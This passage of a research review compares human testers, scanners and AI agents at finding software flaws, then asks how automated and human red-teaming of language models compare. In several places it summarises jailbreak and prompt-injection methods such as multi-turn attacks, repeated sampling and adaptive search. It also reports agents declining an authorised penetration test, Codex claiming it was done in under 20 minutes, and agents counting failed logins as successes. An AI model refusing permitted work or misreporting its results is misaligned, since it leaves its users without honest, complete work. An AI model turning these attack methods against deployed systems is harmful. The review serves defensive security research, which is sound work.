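Wang and colleagues also searched a pool of 60 popular projects, skipping any that took more than an hour to understand, and found 22 new flaws. They had two false alarms, both because their rules were too strict, which shows that people as well as tools can be wrong about what a program is supposed to do. In one, a program wrote a login token to a log file, which their rule forbade, but the program had already cancelled the token.

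Writing the rules does not seem to require much expertise. Eleven students each annotated six unfamiliar programs, and their rules exposed the known flaw in 55 of the 66 cases. On average they took between 40 and 86 minutes per program. Seven of the eleven failures were on one program, whose flaw involved permissions that were hard to work out from the code.

A written rule is useful when the developer has tried to enforce it and failed. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a program blocks certain web addresses, but a bug in a standard Python library lets a slightly altered address through. The developer knew the rule and had written a check that looked correct. A rule about which addresses the program may actually contact still catches the failure. The benefit is less clear when no check exists, because anyone who can write the rule could have the flaw fixed instead. A shop owner who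 thinks to test for "one use per order" could ask the developer to add that check. Wang and colleagues concede this for the program that most of the students failed on, since a developer who knows that a page needs protection can protect it.

Anota also covers a narrower range of flaws than Wang and colleagues suggest by calling them business-logic flaws. Most involve access to pages, files or secrets, and none is much like the coupon flaw. The system needs source code, so it isn't a substitute for a black-box scanner.

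The researchers' last comparison used 35 flaws from four deliberately vulnerable applications. The fuzzer found all 35 with written rules and none without them, even when the researchers gave it the exact inputs that trigger the flaws. This is partly because the fuzzer notices only crashes on its own. ZAP, an ordinary scanner with its own list of symptoms, found 17, so many of these flaws leave signs that a general tool can recognise. But poor search cannot explain why the fuzzer found none, because it already had the right inputs. Better search can help a tool reach a flaw, but the tool also needs a statement of what should not happen before it can report one.

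## Do AI agents that test websites and networks still miss what people find?

An AI penetration-testing agent might be able to work out for itself what should not happen on a site. It can read a shop's pages and infer, as a customer would, that each coupon is good for one order. It can also plan, so it should handle long sequences of steps better than the scanners of 2010 did. Adam Doupé, who led the study of those scanners, now works on such agents. His paper with Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, describes using agents with the same iterative procedure to look for flaws in Windows drivers, the Linux kernel, device firmware and web applications.

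By late 2026, agents could mostly handle long sequences of steps. One broke into a hardened practice network on every attempt, without help. Agents did much worse with unstated rules. In an October 2026 test of business-logic flaws, the best agent found its target in 23.11% of attempts. But the test had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

### Agents and professionals on the same network

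The most direct comparison is still the December 2025 university study by Lin and colleagues. Each of its ten professionals received $2,000 and an ordinary student's account on the network, and could work for up to ten hours over four days. The agents used the same kind of virtual machine as the professionals. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only its first ten hours counted.

The score for each valid finding depended on how hard the flaw was to detect (*D*), how hard it was to exploit (*E*) and how serious it was (*W*). A critical flaw had a *W* of 8, a high-severity one 5, and the least serious kind 1. A tester who exploited the flaw scored *D* + *E* + *W*, while one who only confirmed that the conditions for the flaw were present scored *D* − 0.2*E* + *W*. For example, a high-severity flaw with a *D* of 3 and an *E* of 4 is worth 12 points if exploited and 7.2 if only confirmed. Penetration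 tests usually favour flaws that are easy to exploit, but Lin and colleagues deliberately rewarded difficulty.

One version of ARTEMIS used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of five models to supervise and Claude Sonnet 4 to do the work. The table shows both versions and some of the other testers.

| Tester | Reports | Valid | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
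| First-placed professional | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Third-placed professional | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Fourth-placed professional | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-placed professional | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
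| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. This ranking doesn't depend much on the unusual scoring, since the mixed version would also have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. They contrast that $60 with $18 an hour for ARTEMIS, but the $18 version used only GPT-5 and came seventh. Both ARTEMIS figures cover only the use of the models, so they leave out the time of the researcher who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them.

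Scores depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, an agent from earlier research. Codex reported that it had finished in under 20 minutes. Three other agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled while still exploring the network. A poor result for one agent is therefore weak evidence of what the same model could do in another.

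### What ARTEMIS missed

The better version of ARTEMIS had nine valid findings, so it missed at least 40 of the 49 flaws the professionals found, most of which only one or two people had reported. Even the two most productive professionals each missed at least 36. ARTEMIS therefore found far fewer flaws than the ten professionals together, but about as many as one good tester.

It would be fairer to compare a group of ten people with a group of agents, or with several runs of one agent. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) tested penetration-testing agents three times each on the same targets and pooled the findings. Pooling substantially raised the share of known flaws found by some agents, even though they remembered nothing between runs. Its effect differed considerably even among agents with the same underlying model. Lin and colleagues did not run ARTEMIS often enough to show how much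 of the gap of 40 pooling would close.

ARTEMIS missed some flaws because it could not work well with graphical screens. Eight of the ten professionals found a web page that gave anyone remote control of a set of Windows machines, but using it meant working with a graphical screen in a browser. ARTEMIS looked up known problems with the product, reported some minor faults in the page's settings and moved on. It also reported failed logins as successful, because the server answered with a code meaning "OK" while sending it back to the login page, where anyone looking at the screen would have seen the login form again.

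Working from the command line helped ARTEMIS on another machine. Six professionals exploited a flaw in a server with a modern web interface, but none exploited the same flaw in an older server, because their browsers blocked connections that used its outdated encryption. Both versions of ARTEMIS connected to the older server without a browser and broke in.

Lin and colleagues then chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version five levels of hints, the weakest of which named only the machine. ARTEMIS found each flaw at least once, but it needed the strongest hint to find a SQL injection. The researchers conclude that it struggled to identify what to look for, since it could carry out the attack once it knew. It also tended to miss the target flaw when it submitted many reports, probably because it moved on after finding something minor on the same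 machine.

The study has several limitations. Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually takes one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The winning professional had explored the network's public side before the official start. Ten people are too few for statistical tests.

The choice of target matters more than any of these for the old question of what scanners miss. Lin and colleagues mostly describe default passwords, outdated servers, unsafe settings and injections, which are types of flaw that scanners also look for. ARTEMIS did well at finding and exploiting them across a large network, but the study barely tested whether it could recognise a broken business rule.

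### Choosing where to look

The hints and other tests suggest that agents have trouble choosing a direction. For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular built ten websites modelled on real break-ins. Each site hid a piece of text, called a flag, that an attacker could read only by exploiting the site's flaw. Models from mid-to-late 2025 solved nine of the ten, including one that took 23 steps and another with a flaw in the logic of user sessions. The companies counted a site as solved if some runs succeeded, and on the session flaw the models succeeded in 30% to 60% of runs.

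In the one unsolved challenge, the password was in the public history of the company's code, on a different website. The agents kept attacking the original site, while a human tester realised that this wasn't working and looked elsewhere. When the companies gave the agents the whole domain instead of a single site, they no longer found all nine flags, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The agents jumped between sites and followed few leads in depth.

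The same report describes a real investigation into how an intruder had entered a customer's system. An agent received three addresses from an initial search and attacked them for about an hour, taking about 500 actions, without getting in. A person then searched with a much longer list of likely addresses, found an exposed management page that still had its default password, and got in within about five minutes. This was a single case, and the person had just watched the agent's approach fail. But the agent could have run the longer search, and it kept to the addresses it had been given.

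*AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested six agents on real web applications and found that most did substantially better when given the addresses of the vulnerable pages. Scanners missed flaws for a related reason when their crawlers never reached the right page. An agent can usually reach the page, but on a large site it may use up its budget elsewhere. The agents also reported real flaws that were not on the benchmark's list, and so would not count toward a score based on that list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images.

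### Long attacks on practice networks

The strongest evidence that agents can handle many steps comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute is a government body that tests advanced models and builds simulated company networks for them to attack.

The Last Ones, one of the AI Security Institute's earlier networks, has weak defences and a planted route of 32 steps. The institute first compared models on a budget of 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off.

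In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole route, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps. GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Zero Energy is a harder network, with stronger security controls and no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its networks before. A conventional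 scanner cannot do this because it works from a fixed set of inputs.

The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit these models' help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test's other limits. Nobody was defending the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended, though no passwords. The institute did not compare the models with human attackers. The network took five months to build, a figure some news reports misinterpreted when they said the model had done in five hours what took people five months.

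The main result still holds. The models found a route nobody had planned for them and followed it for hours, recovering from failures on the way. Evidence from earlier in 2026 was less clear. *AgentCyberRange*, published in June, still named multi-step planning as a main bottleneck, and its best performer, GPT-5.5, did not fully compromise one of its networks. The models that solved Zero Energy came later.

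AI agents can still fail at long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges at the highest level.

AI agents already outperform people without professional training on standard hacking exercises. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, reused a set of challenges from an earlier study. In that study, novices and technically skilled users had up to eight hours and help from 2025 chatbots, but almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code, an agent running 2026 models, solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20.

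However, attacking a network is a poor test of whether an agent understands unstated rules. The agent starts with a goal, and control of a machine is easy to recognise. It can take any route and never has to decide whether the company meant to allow each step. A tester looking for the coupon flaw has no such target, so when she sees a price go down, she has to judge whether it should have.

### Flaws that the agents fail to recognise

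Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, measured recognising a flaw separately from exploiting it. They ran several agents on 30 small web applications, each with one planted flaw and a flag to capture. Their best designs, which used GPT-5, solved 19 of the 30, and so did Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5. In one design, a planner had to name the flaw before another component attacked it. The planner named the right flaw in 23 applications, and the agent exploited 19 of those. Claude Code also failed to recognise the flaw in the seven applications where the planner failed.

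The agents couldn't exploit the script flaws because they had no browser to run scripts in, although the planner recognised all three. Giving them a browser would fix that. With business-logic flaws, the agents kept looking for injections and faulty settings instead of working out how the application was meant to work. Bouchari and colleagues present the total of 19 as below human level, but the human score is 30 only because they chose 30 challenges they had already solved by hand. The logic category also contained only three challenges, and the models tested by Wiz Research and Irregular solved a session-logic flaw, so agents don't always miss this kind of flaw.

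AnonVul, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, is a much larger test of the same ability. Its 132 business-logic flaws all come from real software, and their discoverers made them public between January 2025 and March 2026. To keep models from recalling flaws they may have read about in training, Yang and colleagues removed names, version numbers and other identifying details from each application, while keeping its roles, permissions and procedures.

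Graylog, a log-management program, had a flaw that let ordinary users create access tokens for an administrator. It checked whether users could create tokens for themselves, then created one for whichever account they had named. Agents often began by trying to recall known Graylog flaws. After the researchers renamed the program "operations-console", renamed the address involved and disguised 13 other details, the discovery rate for this flaw fell by 40% across all models and settings.

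Each agent had two attempts at each flaw, one with access to only the running application and one with access to the source code as well. Each attempt could last up to 20 minutes and cost up to $5.

| Model | Running application only | With source code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.70% | 26.52% | 23.11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.91% | 21.21% | 18.56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.36% | 25.00% | 18.18% |
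| GLM 5.2 | 13.64% | 21.21% | 17.42% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.55% | 6.82% | 5.68% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1.52% | 7.58% | 4.55% |

Access to source code raised the agents' combined success rate from 11.11% of attempts to 18.06%. It helped every agent, GPT-5.4 most of all. But the agents did not always test the problems they noticed in the code. Kimi K2.6 saw that a function for stopping jobs in n8n, a program for automating office tasks, never checked who owned the job, but it didn't try to stop another user's job. Across both settings, with and without source code, the agents together found 63 of the 132 flaws and missed the other 69.

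The agents did best on access control flaws, with a success rate 11.7 percentage points higher than on the rest. The rule these flaws break is often nearly universal, since few applications are meant to let one user read or change another's private records. The agents' success rate on workflow flaws was 11.9 points lower than on the rest. No agent found any of the flaws that experts had labelled as depending on semantic context, where a tester has to interpret what something means in that application.

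The published rates imply that that zero comes from only six flaws, or 72 attempts. If six flaws were picked at random from the 132, the chance that all six were unsolved would be about 2%. So the result is probably more than bad luck, but Yang and colleagues compared many categories, and one of them had to come last.

### Steps or rules?

Yang and colleagues also classified all 1,353 failed attempts. In the largest group, 34.6%, the agent failed to infer the rule about who should be unable to do what, and when. In another 24.2%, it lost control of its own test, for example by repeating the same steps or losing an account it needed. In most of the rest, it looked in the wrong place or misjudged a result. MiniMax M2.5 made nearly the same mistake as ARTEMIS, taking a server's "OK" for success when the page itself refused access.

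The mix of failures differs between strong and weak agents, which bears on whether steps or rules are the obstacle. Kimi K2.6, one of the two weakest, lost control in 56% of its failures. For Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest, that share was 9%, and 59% of its failures came from not inferring the rule. This would make sense if better models first learn to carry out long tasks reliably and are then left with the rules they cannot guess. The pattern is tentative because it rests on only six agents. GPT-5.4 also doesn't fit it well, since half its failures came from looking in the wrong place.

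In Gitea, a program for sharing code, a collaborator with read-only permission could download a release that its owner had not yet published. The attack took a single request, and the only difficulty was recognizing that it broke a rule. Opus 4.8 found the flaw by examining the running application. GPT-5.4, with the same access, reported four real defects but missed this one because it did not identify the release as unpublished.

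To find other flaws, an agent must combine facts it already has. One flaw in Keycloak, a program that manages logins, involved impersonating a user whose account had been disabled. Agents separately found the function for exchanging login tokens and the disabled user, but none combined the two in 12 attempts.

An agent working with people may do better. Over two weeks, staff at the AI Security Institute used various models to look for faulty settings in the institute's own cloud platform, and found one that let an attacker impersonate other users. This flaw resembles the Graylog flaw. Because staff took part in the search, the result doesn't measure what the models would have found alone.

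### Restoring the names

Yang and colleagues restored the software's name and version for 20 of the flaws and ran the agents again. The agents found the flaw in 98 of 240 attempts (40.83%), up from 51 (21.25%). Of these attempts, 64 changed from failure to success and 17 from success to failure. With Copyparty, a file-sharing program, successes rose from 2 to 12 in 12 attempts. The names could also mislead the agents. With Gitea, Kimi K2.6 recalled several old flaws and spent the attempt investigating them.

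Yang and colleagues see this mainly as evidence that agents rely on memory. In 24.2% of attempts with names, agents did draw on knowledge of particular past flaws or types of flaw in that product. But a model's memory of a product may also include what its roles are for and what each should be able to do, which would supply the missing rule. With the names restored, failures to infer the rule made up only 4.9% of all failures, compared with 34.6% in the main test. The comparison is rough, because the main test covered all 132 flaws and the researchers assigned some poorly recorded failures to loss of control by default.

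Which figure matters depends on what someone wants tested. A penetration tester who meets Graylog on a client's network knows its name, and can read its manual and its list of past flaws. For widely used software, then, removing the names makes the task harder than it is in practice. A shop that a company built for itself has no public history to recall, and there the lower figure is probably the better guide. (The 20 flaws were a deliberate mixture of ones the agents had found and missed, so neither figure is an estimate for business-logic flaws in general.)

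### The missing comparisons

Because 20 minutes is a short limit, Yang and colleagues retested ten flaws that all six agents had missed, allowing 60 minutes and $50 per attempt. They also added GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Eight of the 160 planned attempts succeeded, on three of the ten flaws. Five of those eight finished within the original limits, so a second try or a newer model seems to have helped at least as much as the extra time. GPT-5.6 Sol made four of the successful attempts, but on Grav, a program for building websites, it spent the full hour and $27.62 testing ideas about password resets and login sessions and never got to the actual flaw.

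The provider's safeguards blocked all 20 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, so one of the strongest agents at long attacks has no score on unstated rules. The institute had tested the same model on Zero Energy with its safeguards off, so the two results cannot be compared. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy but had more successes than any other model on the ten AnonVul flaws in this second test, and a model that solved Zero Energy might do even better.

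AnonVul has no human baseline either. People originally found each of its 132 flaws, but without a 20-minute limit and possibly while looking for something else. The benchmark also counts only the designated flaw, so an agent that reports a different genuine flaw scores zero. A professional given 20 minutes to find one particular flaw in an unfamiliar program would often fail too. The students who tested OpenMRS averaged about one distinct flaw per hour, of any kind, on a system they had studied for a whole course. Without a trial, nobody can tell whether a professional would beat 23%.

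## What do the web studies predict for the testing of AI systems?

The web studies do not settle whether people or programs find more flaws. On WackoPicko, the students found almost twice as many as eleven scanners combined. But on Tolven, one of the medical-records systems that Austin, Holmgreen and Williams tested, a scanner found 22 flaws, while one person exploring by hand for 15 hours found none. Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier study counted scanner results more generously, roughly one flaw for every alert, though that would not explain why the person found none.

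The studies agree much better about which flaws scanners miss. That suggests five predictions about the testing of language models and AI agents. They are inferences from the web results, and the web researchers did not make them:

1. Tools that send single prepared prompts will miss failures that need several turns of conversation or a particular earlier state.
2. Automated tools will do worst where the harm depends on a rule specific to one deployment, meaning one product or service built on a model.
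3. The gap between people and automated tools will narrow where a person supplies the path or the rule and a machine can check success.
4. People and automated attackers will find partly different failures.
5. A clean automated report will be weak evidence about types of failure that the tool does not test for.

### Failures that take several steps

The first prediction is that a tool that sends one prompt and reads one reply would miss failures that take several steps to appear. On WackoPicko, most scanners could not get through the comment form's preview and confirmation unaided. Similarly, a chatbot might refuse a request made outright but grant it after a long conversation on related subjects, and an agent might save a planted note in its memory and act on it a week later.

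*T-MAP* (2026) describes much the same limitation in earlier automated red-teaming. Most methods looked for a single successful attack, and even those that searched for a variety of attacks worked mainly with text. They did little to explore failures that arise when an agent uses several tools in a row. *T-MAP* presents a program that searches over sequences of actions instead. Its success would show that the limitation belongs to tools that send single prompts, not to automation in general. The prediction would still stand, because it concerns those single-prompt tools.

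The prediction would be wrong if a static set of single prompts exposed most of the failures that longer attacks find on the same system. This is quite possible for chatbots, because a chatbot's state is mostly the text of the conversation so far, and one long prompt can hold as much text as ten short ones. A website keeps its state in a database that visitors cannot edit directly. An agent is more like a website, because part of its state is in files, mailboxes and other people's records.

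### Rules that belong to one deployment

The coupon flaw is the main reason for the second prediction. Doupé and colleagues concluded that scanners did not check for flaws of this kind. Suppose that an airline's customer-service agent may refund flexible tickets but not cheap ones. If it wrongly refunds a cheap ticket, its reply looks as ordinary as it would for a flexible one. General tools look for behaviour that nearly every developer would forbid, such as giving instructions for a weapon, just as scanners look for SQL injection.

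*AgenTest* (2026) finds this gap in existing tests of agents, which cover security but not the business rules of a particular field. It also describes two complications. Agents rely partly on a model to interpret plain-language instructions at run time, whereas ordinary software has such rules written in code. A violation may also appear only in an intermediate message or action. If the airline's agent reads out another passenger's booking and then processes a refund correctly, the final records will not show the disclosure.

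The prediction would be refuted if an automated attacker with no information about a deployment's rules found violations of those rules as readily as it found general failures. More searching alone may not make this possible. When Yang and colleagues gave the model Kimi K2.6 extra time on XWiki, a program for running wikis, it made 138 tool calls and still missed the flaw. They found that more searching prolonged the guessing without helping the agent work out which rule to test. In that case an AI was attacking ordinary software, but an AI attacking another AI would also need to know the rule.

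An attacking program might learn an AI agent's rules more easily than scanners could learn the coupon rule, which was hidden from them. An agent's developer often has to write the rules down in standing instructions, known as a system prompt, and a tester working for the developer can give that text to the attacking program.

### Supplying the path or the rule

Help made a large difference to web tools when it supplied what they lacked, such as a demonstration for the Flash form or written rules for Wang and colleagues' fuzzer. Showing scanners the coupon page did not help, because they still had no rule to apply there.

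For agents, some of this help may come from a program. *AgenTest* extracts business rules from the system prompt, the descriptions of the agent's tools and general knowledge of the field, then rewrites them as three-part specifications. One for the airline might be "given a cheap ticket, when the customer asks for a refund, then the agent must refuse." A program can generate conversations from such a specification and check their outcomes. The method has a weakness that Waler also had on the web. If the developer forgot to write a rule down, the tool can recover it only if the rule is common in that line of business.

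*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) converts existing customer-service scenarios into safety tests. The original scenarios measure whether an agent completes its task while following strict rules, and their simulated customers don't try to cheat. The converted tests use several cooperating models to push the agent into breaking its policy, which exposes violations that the original tests could miss. The policy came with the scenarios, so this result supports the third prediction more than it counts against the second.

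A fair test of the third prediction would run the same automated attacker with and without the rule, and compare both results with people's. The prediction fails if the rule makes no difference, or if people stay equally far ahead when the attacker has it. Even if the prediction holds, people would still have to work out what to test for. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) used automated tools on pairs of programs, then tested each program by hand for problems that depend on what the application is for, such as a customer changing a price or quantity. For every manual test, the researchers recorded how a secure program should behave. A script could easily repeat those tests, but a person had to think of them first, and the researchers acknowledge that this is laborious and never exhaustive.

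### Overlap and clean reports

The fourth prediction rests mainly on OpenMRS, where Elder and colleagues recorded how many flaws only one technique found.

| Technique | Flaws found | Found by no other technique |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 157 |
| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 11 |
| Black-box scanners | 23 | 13 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 822 |

The 62 people who explored the same system had therefore missed more than half of the vulnerabilities the scanners found. WackoPicko is a counterexample, since the students there found everything the scanners did. If either people or automated tools repeatedly found everything the other did in AI systems, the prediction would be wrong, and the weaker tester would add nothing except perhaps speed.

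Overlap is harder to measure when the attacker's own results vary from run to run. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran AI penetration-testing agents 400 times against one unchanging target. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded fully in 56% of runs and took 98 different paths in 100 runs. With Gemini Flash-Lite, it succeeded in 85%. An attacker that finds a failure in 56% of runs has a 44% chance of missing it in one run, but only about a 9% chance of missing it in all of three independent runs. If a person finds something that one automated run missed, or the run finds something that the person missed in one afternoon, the difference may be luck.

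By 2010, several security standards, including the payment-card industry's, required scanning, and Doupé and colleagues warned that naive use of scanners gave a false sense of security. A scanner can give a clean report on a large area it hasn't tested. In OpenMRS, the scanners reported no failures in logging and monitoring, where manual testers found 12. None of the four techniques found any outdated components, but the researchers had left out the tools that look for them, so this result isn't evidence that OpenMRS had none.

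AI testing seems to have similar blind spots. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers concentrate on the model and neglect how it works inside applications and affects the world outside them. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) covers failures without an attacker, in which a user makes a harmless or ambiguous request and the agent causes damage because it misjudges its surroundings. It tries to measure how much of the range of unsafe outcomes a set of tests covers. An excellent test of prompt injection could miss nearly all the failures that involve no attacker.

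Website testers and AI testers may also each skip what the other tests. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) discuss a review of 69 papers on conventional red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the papers on conventional red teams described an attack on an AI component. All of the papers on AI red teams did, but none reported scanning the system or exploiting its ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues point out that real attackers use whichever part of a system is weakest.

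The fifth prediction could fail for AI systems in a way that is unlikely for websites. Repairing a SQL injection flaw doesn't fix a flaw in how the site handles coupons, but training a model to be more careful might make it resist many types of attack at once. If low success rates for tested types of attack reliably meant low rates for untested types, a clean report would be stronger evidence of security than the web studies suggest.

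### How AI systems differ from websites

A language model's failures, unlike most of a website's, are rates, so persistence pays. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier study of jailbreaks and put each one to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that makes replies more random. They used no jailbreak. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests, by their judge's count. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had scored 88%, though with a different judge. (Many of the requests were fairly harmless, so neither figure is a good measure of danger.)

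A second experiment shows why repetition works. At most settings, the average chance that a single try would succeed stayed near 20%, but more randomness raised the chance of at least one success in 49 tries because it moved more requests from practically no chance of success to a small one. A program can exploit small chances with far less effort than a person can. This advantage has no close equivalent in the web studies, and it favours automation even when the program's attacks are no better than a person's.

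Repair also differs between ordinary software and AI systems. Sinha and colleagues observe that ordinary software flaws tend to come from isolated mistakes, which a small change to the code often fixes, while many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Some flaws in processors and in the internet's routing system can't be completely repaired either. Repairing a model often means retraining it, and the model may learn to resist known attacks but not new ones. When Nasr and colleagues tested a model trained against prompt injection, 2% of static attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of adaptive ones. Replaying an old attack, which is a sensible way to check that a website's flaw is gone, is therefore a much poorer check on a retrained model.

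Testing also has to keep pace with releases because, as *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) points out, each update to a commercial agent changes how attacks lead to harm. The paper's automated attacker found a core of weaknesses that recurred across coding agents and others that appeared only in particular settings. An automated tool could check each new product for the recurring weaknesses, but would have to search again for the others.

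The most serious problem with the analogy is that an automated attacker can now read a document such as an airline's refund policy, discuss it with the agent under test and change its approach when that agent objects. This ability has not been enough so far on ordinary software, where even the best automated attacker missed most of AnonVul's business-logic flaws. But it weakens the main reason for the first two predictions.

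### The precedent of adversarial images

According to Nasr and colleagues, people have generally produced the best new attacks in computer security, using programs as tools. The exceptions are attacks that reduce to a simple search, such as password guessing and fuzzing.

By contrast, simple algorithms that needed little computation were far better than any human at breaking the defences of image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Researchers discovered that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker with access to the classifier's internal workings can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacking program changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, limits the changes so that the picture still looks the same, and repeats. A person could hardly adjust thousands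 of pixels this way by hand, so the human's job was to write the code.

This method is hard to apply to text, because a word such as "refund" can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. The program has to estimate a useful direction and then jump to a real word, and a small change in wording may alter the model's behaviour unpredictably. One well-known method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to write an ending of 20 tokens. It also needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. If the only feedback is whether an attempt succeeded or failed, the program can't measure whether it is getting closer.

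Partly for these reasons, Nasr and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that testing language models had more in common with computer security. They added that people were often the more successful attackers "at this moment in time". Their search program already avoided some of the obstacles. One language model rewrote whole attacks in ordinary language, while another graded each attempt from 1 to 10 and commented on it. This feedback allowed the program to distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts without access to the target's internals.

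Language models could therefore follow either precedent, and perhaps both. Success was easy to define for image attacks: the classifier had to give the wrong label to a picture that had barely changed. Some AI failures are nearly as easy to define, such as an agent sending a file to a forbidden address. A program that can make many queries and get useful feedback might outperform people at finding these failures, as it did with images. An improper refund is harder to identify because grading the attempt requires knowing the airline's policy. The web studies will have been a good guide if automated attackers outperform people on the first kind of failure but do worse on the second. If they outperform people on both without anyone supplying the rules, the image precedent will have been the better guide.

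## Do people or automated attackers break language models more often?

Four comparisons published between August 2024 and July 2026 give conflicting answers. People did better in August 2024 and October 2025, while automated attackers did better in April 2025 and July 2026. The gap was widest in July 2026, when an attacker that OpenAI had trained for the purpose succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. This is good evidence that a program can now write better hidden instructions than a typical human attacker. It is still unclear whether a program can outdo a crowd of people, or one person with time for a long conversation.

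### Conversations against single prompts

By 2024, several research groups had trained models to resist jailbreaks and reported that automated attacks rarely succeeded. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four of these defences against experienced human testers, most of whom had attacked at least three leading models before those models were released. Each defence was applied to Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. The testers tried to get the model to answer 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection.

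Each tester used an ordinary chat window and had at most 30 minutes per request. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them broke it. The table gives the share of requests broken.

| Defence | Human testers | Best single program | Programs pooled |
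|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The programs' results on CYGNET come from the paper that introduced it, because its developers keep the model private.

Li and colleagues summarise their result as human success rates above 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates under automated attack. In the table, only LAT and CYGNET meet both conditions. People succeeded on about half the requests against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than RR did, but people broke it more often, so the automated results were a poor guide even to which defence was stronger.

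Li and colleagues stress that the human and automated rates are not directly comparable. People could keep talking to the model for up to half an hour, and 92% of their successful attacks took more than one turn. The programs had to succeed with one prompt, and they ran on default settings with a limit on steps rather than time. People could also choose among three levels of randomness in the model's replies. Two of the programs, however, could see the model's internal workings, which the people could not.

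To separate these effects, a study would have to restrict people to a single prompt or let a program hold a conversation. Crescendo, an automated conversational attack, already existed, but its code was not public when Li and colleagues ran their tests. Their study is good evidence that single-prompt tools miss failures that take several turns, but it can't show how much of the gap came from human ingenuity.

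### Users who wrote scripts

Eight months later, Mulla and colleagues reported the opposite result. They analyzed website records of 1,674 users over 400 days and 30 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. All of a user's attempts at one challenge counted as a single case. Users solved the challenge in 69.5% of cases where they used any automation and 47.6% where they worked only by hand. The rate was 76.9% for scripts alone and 63.1% for scripts combined with manual work.

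Automation was rare. Mulla and colleagues found it in 347 of about 6,630 cases, or 5.2%, though they describe that percentage as a share of users in one place and a share of attacks in another.

Much of the advantage probably came from persistence. Mulla and colleagues report averages of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8 per manual session. The automated average can't be right for all 868 sessions they classed as automated, because that would mean nearly twice as many attempts as the whole dataset contains. If the manual average is correct, automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts, which is still nine times as many. In one session, a script failed 613 times before a request exposed a hidden database table. Mulla and colleagues think someone typing by hand would have given up after a few dozen failures.

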